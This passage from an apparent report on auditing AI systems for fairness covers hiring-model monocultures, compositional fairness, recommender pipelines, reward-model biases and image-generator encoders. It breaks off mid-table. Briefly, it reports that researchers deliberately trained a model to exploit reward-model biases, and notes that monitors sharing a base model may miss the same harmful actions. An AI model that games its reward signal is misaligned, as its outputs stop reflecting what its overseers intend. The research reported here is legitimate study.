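Even complete records can mislead an auditor who averages over too many jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games made by the vendor pymetrics to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of current employees in a role from that of other people. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the study a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. Employers are unlikely to consider applicants who are not recommended.

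Taken together, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. But American guidelines apply the test to each job separately. This matters because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a vendor whose models recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still show equal rates overall.

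They therefore calculated a separate ratio for every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. Because the ratio for a position with few applicants can fall below 0.8 by chance, they also required the difference in selection rates to be at least 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hundreds of tests would still produce some false alarms, so they applied a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

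| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Adverse impact, usual threshold | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Adverse impact, stricter threshold | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions (stricter threshold) | 25.9% | 14.7% |

If those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants would have passed. The true number may be higher, since about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. However, the study has no independent measure of how well anyone would have done the job, and adverse impact is grounds for an investigation rather than proof of illegal discrimination. Auditors should calculate ratios for each position, which New York's guidance for Local Law 144 does not require.

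The same data suggest a problem that an audit of any one position would miss. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. The average application had a 41.8% chance of failing, so if the ten results were independent, only about one applicant in 6,000 would fail them all. The study's baseline, which uses the positions' actual rejection rates, also predicted significantly fewer people without a recommendation than there were. Some employers shared a model, and the other models used mostly the same games, whose results pymetrics kept for 330 days, so someone applying to ten employers had fewer than ten separate chances.

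Some repeated rejection would happen without any sharing, because a weak candidate may fail everywhere even when the assessors are independent. Bommasani and colleagues respond with data from an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. The rate of repeated rejection in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce. However, the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenters designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that could make the same person fail repeatedly.

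### How fair parts can make an unfair whole

In Barcelona, the whole pipeline looked fairer than its parts, but the reverse can also happen. In *Practical Compositional Fairness*, Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021) imagine a website that ranks books by multiplying two predictions: the chance that a reader clicks on a book and the rating the reader would then give it.

| | Book 1 (non-white author) | Book 2 (non-white author) | Book 3 (white author) | Book 4 (white author) |
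|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Ranking the books by click rate alone gives the order 2, 4, 3, 1, and ranking them by rating alone gives 1, 3, 4, 2. Either way, each group has one book in the top half. But when the website multiplies the two predictions, the top two books are both by white authors.

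Each group averages 0.25 on both predictions, so neither component favours any group. The bias comes from multiplying the two predictions. Every book's predictions add up to 0.5, and two numbers with a fixed sum have a larger product the closer together they are. The formula therefore gives higher scores to books that are middling on both than to books that are high on one and low on the other, and here the white authors wrote the middling books.

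Wang and colleagues also prove a condition under which fairness does carry over from the parts to the whole. Multiplying scores is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so they work with log scores. A component is fair in their sense if both groups have the same median log score, which puts half of each group in the top half of the ranking. The difficulty is that medians, unlike means, don't generally add up. In a symmetric distribution, however, the median equals the mean. So if each group's log scores are symmetric on each component, and their sums are symmetric too, then within each group

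median of the sum = mean of the sum = sum of the means = sum of the medians

Each component is fair, so the sum of the medians is the same for both groups, and the combined scores therefore have equal medians.

The books don't meet the theorem's starting assumption. The median of the non-white authors' log click rates corresponds to a click rate of √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.20, while for the white authors it is √(0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.24. The click component looks fair when the auditor ranks books by click rate, but it is not fair on the log scale, which matters because the website multiplies the scores. The same is true of the ratings.

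### Finding which component matters most

Real scores may not be symmetric, so Wang and colleagues also offer a test that auditors can run on a system's own data. The auditor picks a component and gives group B's highest-scoring item the score of group A's highest-scoring item, then does the same for the second-highest, and so on. Both groups now have the same range of scores from that component, and the order within each group is unchanged. The auditor then recalculates the final ranking to see how much of the disparity remains. This test performs step 4 of the procedure with arithmetic instead of human stand-ins, and it requires no retraining.

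The researchers tried the test on a large commercial recommender with three components, one predicting clicks and two predicting different signs of user satisfaction. To measure fairness, they took pairs of items from different groups where a user had clicked only one item, and checked whether the system had ranked that item higher. The system ranked the clicked item higher 74.1% of the time when it came from group B and 58.6% of the time when it came from group A, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. The researchers later retrained the components to be fairer, using slightly different data.

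| Component repaired | Gap after adjusting scores (points) | Gap after retraining (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| First satisfaction signal only | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Second satisfaction signal only | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| All three | 2.4 | 1.3 |

This result is much milder than the book example might suggest. Repairing every component separately, without coordination, nearly closed the gap. The components also interacted very little. The three adjustments reduced the gap by a total of about 17 points when made individually and shifted it by about 18 when made together, from 15.5 in favour of group B to 2.4 in favour of group A.

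The test was less successful at choosing which component to repair first. It ranked the first satisfaction signal as the most important and the second as the least, but retraining gave the opposite order. The change in data may explain some of this discrepancy. Still, the results better support using the test to predict whether repairing all the components will work than using it to prioritize repairs.

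Fairness in the components carried over well to the whole system here because their scores tended to rise and fall together, whereas in the book example they moved in opposite directions. Using synthetic data, Wang and colleagues made two components' scores move in opposite directions for one group only. Repairing both components cut the gap in exposure from 0.54 to 0.25, where 0 means equal exposure. The same repairs brought the gap close to zero when the scores were independent.

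The paper attributes the remaining gap to a failure of the symmetry condition, but differences in spread seem more likely to be the cause. When one group's two scores offset each other, its combined scores cluster around the middle, and the other group takes most of the places at the very top. Those places count heavily because the experiment's measure of exposure gives first place twenty times the weight of hundredth place. An auditor should therefore check how the components' scores correlate within each group before relying on repairs made to each component separately.

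### Components that compete, and decisions that repeat

Components can also interact by competing. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) mostly use a standard called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of a good outcome. They imagine two advertisers, one offering jobs and one selling household goods, competing for a single space on a web page.

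Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, and the job advertiser bids to reach each of them 50% of the time. The household advertiser bids for Ana 80% of the time and for Ben 20%, because Ana buys more household goods, and it wins whenever both advertisers bid. Each advertiser is fair by the standards of its own task, but Ana sees the job advertisement only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time, while Ben sees it 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time. These figures are invented, but Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial standards of similarity, some pair of individually fair advertisers will produce unfair results together, whatever rule decides who wins when both bid. They also cite research by Lambrecht and Tucker on how job advertising meant to be gender-neutral can reach men and women unequally when other advertisers compete for the same people.

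The proposed remedy changes only the connection between the two components. The website first chooses an advertiser by lottery, and only that advertiser may bid. With an even lottery, Ana and Ben would each see the job advertisement 25% of the time. However, the advertising space stays empty more often.

Repairing a component in response to an aggregate figure can be worse than leaving it alone. Suppose the household advertiser bids most heavily for new mothers, and the job advertiser notices that it is reaching too few women. It raises its bids for all women and achieves parity between the sexes. But the extra advertisements go to women without children, and mothers still miss out on them because the household advertiser bids more for mothers. The job advertiser may be unable to detect this, since the law may forbid it to collect data on who is a parent.

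Repeated decisions can also produce disparities. In another of their examples, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of success with each application, while half of group A has a 100% chance and the other half 50%. Both groups average 75%, so they appear equal when a single decision is tested. If everyone applies twice and needs only one success, group B's rate rises to 1 − 0.25² = 93.75%, but group A's average rises only to 87.5%. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the standard compares groups or individuals. The group averages now differ by 6.25 percentage points, but the gap between the most and least successful individuals has shrunk from 50 points to 25.

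Dwork and Ilvento also show that a designer can build a fair system from seemingly unfair components. They conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system can't safely establish whether the system is fair or unfair. These results mainly show what can happen, so they don't conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that separate repairs worked well in one real system.

### Retrieval and weighting

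Auditors can miss some faults because they rarely think to test the parts of a system where those faults occur. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes how large platforms choose what to recommend. A retrieval stage cuts millions of items to hundreds or thousands. Several models then score each remaining item, for example on how likely the user is to view it, click on it or apply for it. Finally, the platform recommends the item with the highest weighted sum of scores. Fairness audits concentrate on the scoring models, even though retrieval and weighting can each cause a disparity on their own.

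Later stages can only choose among the items that retrieval passes on. If retrieval finds a suitable job for 90% of one group of users and 70% of another, perfect scoring still leaves a gap of 20 percentage points. Hsu and colleagues generalise this to systems that predict several outcomes. They measure retrieval quality by the number of good outcomes, such as clicks and applications, that a user can expect from the best item retrieved. They show that if retrieval quality differs by ε between two groups, the groups' benefits differ by at least ε times the smallest weight users place on any outcome, even with ideal scoring and weighting.

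The bound uses a measure of quality that counts every outcome equally, but a group that gets fewer good outcomes could still be better off if it values those outcomes much more. Even so, an auditor should measure what each group loses at retrieval before examining the models that come after it.

The weights used to combine the models' predictions can favour one group even when every model is accurate, so an auditor who tested each model separately would find nothing wrong. Suppose one group prefers jobs that look attractive, so clicks are a good guide to what it wants, while another prefers jobs that suit its background, so applications are a better guide. Platforms usually use the same weights for everyone, since setting them by demographic group could itself count as discrimination. Tuning those weights for the best average result tends to suit the majority.

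Hsu and colleagues suggest tuning the weights for equality between groups as well as average benefit. In simulations on four datasets, one of them synthetic, this approach gave more equal results than random search or tuning for benefit alone, but its average benefit on one dataset was slightly lower than random search's. The differences in groups' preferences were simulated too, so the experiments show that the method can work but not how large the problem is on real platforms.

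### Stages run by different organisations

So far the auditor could, in principle, observe every stage. This is much harder when the stages belong to different companies. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses the word "cascade" for effects that build up as each component acts on what the previous ones produced.

They give the example of a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed," and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside classifier labels the combined text a mental health crisis and returns an intervention plan, and a language model writes a response based on that plan. The company ends up with a formal report about an employee who was briefly stressed. Each component may have worked properly. The classifier might well have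 labeled the employee's message harmless without the added material, so testing it on single messages, as in step 2, would not reveal the problem, but testing it on what the database actually sends, as in step 3, could.

But the auditor may be unable to carry out step 3. The employer can see its own database, the outside service can see the text it receives, and whoever supplied the language model may see nothing once the employer runs it. Neumann and Singh argue that typically no single party can observe the whole chain, which also makes it difficult to decide who should fix a fault. They recommend methods for tracking data as it passes between components and organisations. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how common such failures are. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) provides some evidence from practice. It uses 150 incidents in working systems to identify 23 types of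 failure, classified by where components meet.

Agents make the problem harder because they choose tools and services as they work, so the pipeline may differ from one request to the next. If an agent makes five choices in a row with three options each, it can follow 3⁵ = 243 different paths, and a fault may occur on only a few of them. Since the auditor can't list the stages in advance, the practical alternative is to sample the paths the agent follows in real use. This requires each company involved to keep logs and let the auditor link them.

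## Auditing reward models and text encoders on their own

Unlike the pipeline stages described so far, a reward model runs only during training, not when someone uses the system. It scores a chatbot's answers, and the training process adjusts the chatbot's weights to raise those scores. The text encoder in an image generator runs every time someone uses the system, but its output is a set of numbers that only the next network uses. Developers usually train both components separately from the networks they serve, which makes them look like good candidates for a separate audit.

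Faults in these hidden components can still reach users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how ChatGPT began mentioning goblins far too often. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average response without it. OpenAI compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't, and found that a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style consistently scored the answers with creatures higher. The habit also spread to other personalities, and OpenAI has since removed the faulty reward, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Anthropic researchers have deliberately trained a language model to exploit reward-model biases.

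### How a reward model shapes a chatbot

To make a reward model, a developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks people which answer is better. The developer then takes an existing language model, adapts it to output a single score instead of text, and trains it to score the preferred answer higher. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give the usual training objective, which is to minimise

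loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r is the score, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer people preferred and y⁻ is the other one. The function σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability that people prefer y⁺. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Since only differences matter, a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and an auditor who wants to compare two reward models has to compare the order in which they rank answers.

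The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the chatbot, or "policy", that this training would ideally produce:

π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) ÷ Z(x)

Here π_base(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_r(y|x) is the probability after training. The constant β sets how much the scores count, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers a and b, Z(x) cancels:

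π_r(a) ÷ π_r(b) = (π_base(a) ÷ π_base(b)) × exp(β × (r(a) − r(b)))

Suppose β is 1 and a starting model answers "Love" three times as often as "Freedom" when asked for the greatest thing ever. If the reward model scores "Love" one point higher, the trained chatbot will say it 3 × 2.72, or about 8, times as often as "Freedom". If "Freedom" scores one point higher, the chatbot will give the two answers about equally often.

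### Scoring every possible one-word answer

An auditor can't score every answer a chatbot might give, but can score every answer that is one token long. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, call this exhaustive token search. It works as follows:

1. Choose a question that calls for a value judgement and a very short answer. Theirs was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
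2. Take the first token in the reward model's vocabulary, present it as the answer, and record the score.
3. Repeat this for every other token, including word fragments, emoji, punctuation and scraps of computer code.
4. Sort the tokens by score and examine both ends of the list.

The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens in one family of models and 256,000 in another, so the search takes little compute by the standards of AI research. It scores every token rather than a sample, so the top-ranked token is the best one-token answer according to that reward model. Searching all two-token answers is infeasible, since even the smaller vocabulary allows about 16 billion of them. The auditor needs only black-box access to the reward model, but companies rarely grant even that. When Christian and colleagues wrote, no major laboratory had released a reward model, so they chose ten from RewardBench,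 a public leaderboard. Four were based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family.

Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer, one built from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity" and "wonder" in various spellings, and its lowest mostly to slurs and words about violence. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code.

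Both lists of low-scoring terms also included words for groups of people. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, just above a programming command. The Gemma-based model scored "blacks" about as low as "killers".

The researchers compared the scores with human opinion using EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things and choose which they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users, covering about 7,500 items. The reward models scored these items as answers to a similar question.

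| Item | Rank among website users | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The site's users are volunteers and not a representative sample. They also saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, which might account for the lower rank of "Universe". A fall of more than 6,000 places is much harder to explain that way.

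Christian and colleagues suggest that the cause is training meant to make chatbots harmless. Hateful answers often name a group, people reject those answers, and the reward model learns to give the name a low score. The large fall for "Human sexual activity" fits this explanation, since sexual content also appears in many rejected answers. A search over slightly longer answers also supports it. "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring replies to both the question about the greatest thing and one about the worst thing. A model that had learned to rate the group badly should have given the word a high score as an answer to the second question, so the low scores look more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all. Such a penalty could teach a chatbot to leave people out of answers where they belong. But the developers documented their training data too poorly for anyone to confirm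 the cause.

The search also showed that reward models rank items differently. On the EloEverything items, two reward models put a pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time on average, ignoring ties, compared with 50% for guessing. The average reward model agreed with the website's users about 65% of the time. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

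The reward models also tended to give more common words higher scores. For the question about the worst thing, this held in eight of the ten models even after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. There is no obvious reason for this in people's preferences between answers, but there is one in a language model's original training, which teaches the model which words are common. This suggested that reward models retain something from the language models they started as.

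### "Love", "Freedom" and the base model

Comparing the ten models didn't establish whether the base model was responsible. On its own, the base model explained 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for each model's leaderboard rank. The models also differed in size, developer and training data.

In the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They wrote 54 versions of the question by combining three adjectives, three endings such as "of all time", and three ways of asking for a single word. Half of the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers then scored words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion"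 covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

When prompted for the best thing, reward models built from Llama ranked agency words higher than those built from Gemma did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were prompted for the worst thing, as would be expected if the models differed in values. The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d, were between 0.40 and 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. If the data follow a bell curve, a value of 0.4 means that a random result from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

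The Gemma-based and Llama-based models therefore differ only in degree. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models averaged 2.33 agency words, but still had more communion words, with an average of 3.67.

A dictionary of five moral concerns gave less consistent results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both questions, which looks more like a general tendency to favor those words than a moral preference.

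If reward models inherit their tilt, the language models they started as should have it too. The researchers measured how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer with each of 82 nouns from the dictionary. They found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned versions and the original pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained on human preferences.

They also compared the two language models over a whole vocabulary, by running the formula for the trained chatbot backwards. Take any two language models and suppose that the second is the result of training the first on some unknown reward. Solving for that reward gives

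r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(π₂(y|x) ÷ π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt and so doesn't affect the ranking. (The paper prints β where this has 1/β, which changes only the scale.) This implicit reward is higher for answers that the second model gives more often than the first.

Used directly, the formula mostly turns up junk. A token with a probability of one in a trillion in one model and one in a billion in the other gets a very high reward, although neither model would ever say it. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference in log probabilities by the average of the two probabilities:

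score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p and q are the token's probabilities in the first and second models. The junk token now scores almost zero, while a token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 0.35. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original in the format used for training, all ten words came out on top.

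Of the 85,517 tokens that Gemma and Llama share, "Freedom" scored highest in the direction of Llama. "Love" came second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size. This method requires the probabilities of possible answers but no reward model, so an auditor can use it before a developer chooses a base model.

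The strongest evidence comes from two new reward models that the researchers trained, one from Llama and one from Gemma, on the same 77,000 human preferences with identical settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. In further runs on a different dataset, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 preferences or more. The gap between Llama and a third family, Qwen, persisted even with the largest amount of data they used.

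Another developer's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences. That case is less clear because their training included a step to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings as well. All the new reward models were also small, with 2 or 3 billion weights. The gap probably persists because few of the preferences bear on whether love is better than freedom. On questions the preferences don't cover, the reward model's scores depend on the leanings it started with.

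### Why agreement between related components is weak evidence

Developers and auditors often use one model to check another. The earlier example assumed that two monitors could miss the same harmful actions because they shared a base model. The retraining experiments show that reward models do inherit preferences from their base models, so four Gemma-based reward models that all rank "Love" above "Freedom" do not provide four independent judgements.

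A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much they do provide. If n judges are equally reliable and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With an invented correlation of 0.7, four judges are worth 1.3, and even ten are worth only 1.4. If judges from different families had a correlation of 0.3, four of them would be worth 2.1.

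Judges from different model families are better, but they may share other origins. Low scores for minority groups appeared in both a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model from one developer, so the cause can't be a shared base model, but it could be similar preference data. An auditor should therefore record which base model and which preference data went into each component, including any model used as a judge. Disagreement can be more informative than agreement, because when two reward models trained on the same preferences rank answers differently, something other than those preferences must have caused the difference.

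The chatbot may share a base model with its reward model. In the earlier example, the starting model produced "Love" three times as often as "Freedom". A reward model with the same leaning multiplies that ratio, although it should be an independent check. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also preserves the leaning, so the leaning affects the chatbot through both the reward and the penalty.

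### From one-word answers to a chatbot's behaviour

These rankings don't directly determine what a chatbot will say. In the formula for the trained chatbot, an answer's final probability depends on its starting probability as well as its score. A competent language model is already very unlikely to answer "homosexuals" when someone asks for the greatest thing ever, so the very low score makes almost no difference to that conversation. The penalty would matter if it also applied to longer answers, such as a story about a gay couple, but one-word tests can't show whether it does.

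The top of the list is more informative because it contains answers that a chatbot might give. But the formula describes ideal training, and neither paper's experiments included training a chatbot on the reward models' scores to see what it would say. Christian and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the effect on a finished chatbot remains unclear.

The researchers also tried longer answers, using a method that starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps one for another, guided by gradients. The method requires white-box access and isn't guaranteed to find the best possible answer. The results broadly resembled those for single tokens, with high scores for love and low scores for code. But many of the best answers were ungrammatical strings that a real chatbot would be unlikely to write.

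A more realistic test uses complete answers. He and colleagues take two answers to the same prompt and have a language model suggest a specific behaviour that might explain why one scored higher. They then add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes only if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. This test also requires only black-box access to the reward model.

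Plausible explanations often fail this test. For one reward model, explanations from GPT-4o passed 36% of the time, while those from a smaller model that He and colleagues trained on the results of earlier tests passed 48% of the time. An auditor should therefore treat a language model's account of why an answer scored well as a hypothesis, and test it with the edits before reporting it.

The two methods suit different stages of an audit. One-word search covers every answer in a tiny set, so it can reveal a bias that nobody thought to look for. An auditor who finds that a group's name scores badly could then write pairs of full answers that differ only in whether they mention the group. If the penalty persists, the next step is to test the chatbot itself.

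### How an image generator uses its text encoder

Most research on bias inside image generators has used Stable Diffusion, an open model that turns a text prompt into a picture. Its text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the prompt's meaning. A second network, the denoiser, starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. Each step uses the embeddings through cross-attention, which links parts of the image to words in the prompt. To save computing power, the denoiser works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

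The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) describes a different risk of bias in each component. The encoder may place "doctor" closer to "man" than to "woman". The denoiser may exaggerate an imbalance in its training images. The survey cites a study in which about 10% of the images generated for the prompt "engineer" showed women, although women made up 25% of the engineers in the training data. Compression may discard details such as particular skin tones, and the decoder can't restore them.

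In an end-to-end test, an auditor can count the men and women in the finished pictures but can't attribute the result to one of these components. That requires measuring bias in the embeddings.

Stable Diffusion's encoder makes this easier because it usually comes from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which represents text and pictures in the same space. An auditor can therefore measure whether the embedding of "CEO" is closer to pictures of male or female CEOs. *LightFair* (2025) did this for 80 occupations, then generated 500 images of each. The greater the difference between the two distances, the more the images skewed toward one gender.

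*LightFair* also compared the bias before and after denoising for six occupations. For the encoder, it measured how much closer "nurse", for example, was to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". For the denoiser, it made the same comparison using the average embeddings of the images generated from each of the three prompts. The gap was larger for the images, and the paper concludes that the encoder introduces the bias and the denoiser amplifies it. But comparing the two gaps requires text distances and averaged image distances to be on the same scale, which they may not be. This makes the evidence about how much bias the denoiser adds weaker than the evidence that the encoder is biased.

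Video generators show a similar pattern. In *FairT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) scored how far the embeddings of 16 occupations leaned towards men or women, then generated videos for four of them. The sex of the people in the videos followed the leanings of the embeddings. When the prompt specified a man or a woman, the videos matched it. The researchers conclude that the encoder is the main source of the bias, but the denoiser's ability to draw either sex on request doesn't rule out a default of its own when the prompt leaves the sex unspecified.

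### Correcting the encoder alone or both networks together

If the text encoder introduces the bias, correcting the encoder should be enough to remove it. *LightFair* leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged and fine-tunes the encoder until the embedding of "CEO" is equally far from images of men and of women, without moving it too far from either. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, this reduced the gender bias score from 0.73 to 0.30 and the race score from 0.54 to 0.18, where lower is fairer. The benefit was smaller for prompts that did not follow the researchers' template. On 30 occupation prompts from a public dataset, the gender score fell from 0.61 to 0.48.

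Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, argue that correcting only the text encoder or only the denoiser is not enough to mitigate bias. The denoiser learned to generate images from one encoder's biased embeddings. If a developer changes only the encoder, the denoiser receives inputs unlike those it was trained on and may produce incoherent images. If the developer changes only the denoiser, it still receives biased embeddings.

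Their method represents each network as a graph of concepts, with a number for each pair that measures how closely the network links them. For the encoder, this number is the similarity between the concepts' embeddings. The denoiser has no single embedding for a concept, so the researchers find which of its attention weights most affect how well a picture matches the concept, and compare the results between concepts. A biased network links "nurse" more closely to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". The researchers first retrain the encoder to make the two links equal, then retrain the denoiser to suit the corrected encoder.

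They tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 500 images for each of four occupations. A score of 0 would mean a perfect balance.

| Correction | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Encoder only (fine-tuning) | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| Denoiser only (DiffLens) | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Both networks | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.043 |

Correcting either network alone can achieve almost all of the improvement on gender. The case for correcting both rests more on the results for race and on whether the images remain coherent. Four methods that correct one network all increased the number of images that a vision model judged not to show the requested occupation. Mansi and colleagues report that correcting both reduced this number by 88% compared with the original model, although elsewhere they describe the corrected model's coherence as only comparable to the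 original's.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mansi and colleagues did not include LightFair in their comparison, and it has safeguards that the simplest encoder corrections lack. It limits how far the embeddings can move, and it uses the original encoder for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the overall composition takes shape. When its developers introduced the corrected encoder earlier, unrelated objects appeared in the images, which is the kind of failure Mansi and colleagues predict. A developer can seemingly correct the encoder separately as long as the change is small enough for the denoiser to keep working properly, but keeping the change small may also limit how much bias the correction can remove.

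An auditor can test how much two networks depend on each other by running all four combinations of their original and corrected versions, as with the finder and reader in the earlier pipeline. If the corrected encoder produces good images only with the corrected denoiser, the auditor should treat the pair as one component.

Corrections can also spill over to other concepts. In a separate experiment on removing nudity, Mansi and colleagues moved two related terms closer to the concept of nudity so that a later step would remove them all together. Four other terms that the model had not been trained on also moved closer. Before the removal step, the share of test images containing nudity rose from 48.4% to 60.4%. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so some spillover is unsurprising. After a developer corrects "nurse", an auditor should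 also test "midwife" and "carer".

### Balanced images from unchanged associations

A developer can also balance the images without altering either network. The Fair Diffusion method does this by adding instructions about gender or race when the system generates an image. In *BiasMap*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2025) examined what happens inside the denoiser when the output becomes more balanced.

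The study used cross-attention to find which pixels the model associates with a given word, even one that is not in the prompt. For each image, it made one map for the profession and another for gender, kept the strongest regions of each, and divided the area where the regions overlap by the total area they cover. A score of 1 means the regions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. The test covered 20 occupations, with 100 images of each.

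| Method | Gap between the shares of men and women | Overlap between profession and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 0.363 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 |
| BiasMap's own correction | 0.48 | 0.215 |
| Both corrections | 0.16 | 0.189 |

Chakraborty and colleagues write that "output-level parity does not imply latent fairness." Fair Diffusion narrowed the gap from roughly 80–20 to 57–43, but the overlap rose slightly. BiasMap's correction, which steers each denoising step towards less overlap, reduced the overlap but left most of the gap in place.

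Overlap is weaker evidence of stereotyping than this suggests. All the prompts asked for a photo of a face, so the maps for gender and for "nurse" would naturally both highlight the face. If each map keeps the strongest 30% of pixels, two regions placed at random would score about 0.18. The measure also doesn't distinguish between a model that associates nurses with women and one that associates them with men. A high score shows only that the model draws the two concepts in the same place, which could happen with or without a stereotype.

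The Fair Diffusion result is still useful to an auditor because the method doesn't change the network's weights. Whatever associations produced the 80–20 split are still there, and the added instructions compensate for them, much as the filter in the earlier chatbot example concealed a harmful model. Another company might build a product on the same network without the instructions. An auditor can check for the associations by switching off the instructions and counting again, a black-box test that doesn't depend on interpreting attention maps.

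The tools used for such counts also need checking. Chakraborty and colleagues used CLIP to classify the people in the images as men or women, and Mansi and colleagues used CLIP scores to build their graph of the denoiser. Stable Diffusion's text encoder also comes from CLIP. If CLIP tends to classify a person in a nurse's uniform as a woman, the same fault could affect both the images and the count. Having people label a sample of the images would show whether CLIP has this tendency.

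Most of these experiments used early versions of Stable Diffusion. Mansi and colleagues tested only v1.5, and say that their graphs would have to be built differently for generators with a transformer denoiser. Auditors can reuse the tests on newer systems, but the encoder and denoiser may not contribute to problems there in the same proportions.

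## Tracing a behaviour to parts of a single network

An auditor who has traced a fault to one network, such as a text encoder, may want to know which of its layers or attention heads produce the fault. Finding out takes experiments, nearly all of which require white-box access.

The experiments can support the claim that a network contains some information at a certain point, or the separate claim that it uses that information to produce its output. A model that scores CVs might encode each applicant's sex, because it learned in training to get pronouns right, but ignore that information when scoring. An audit for discrimination usually needs evidence that the model uses the information, which is harder to obtain.

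| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from inputs the auditor has labelled | A small classifier's accuracy on new inputs | The information is present |
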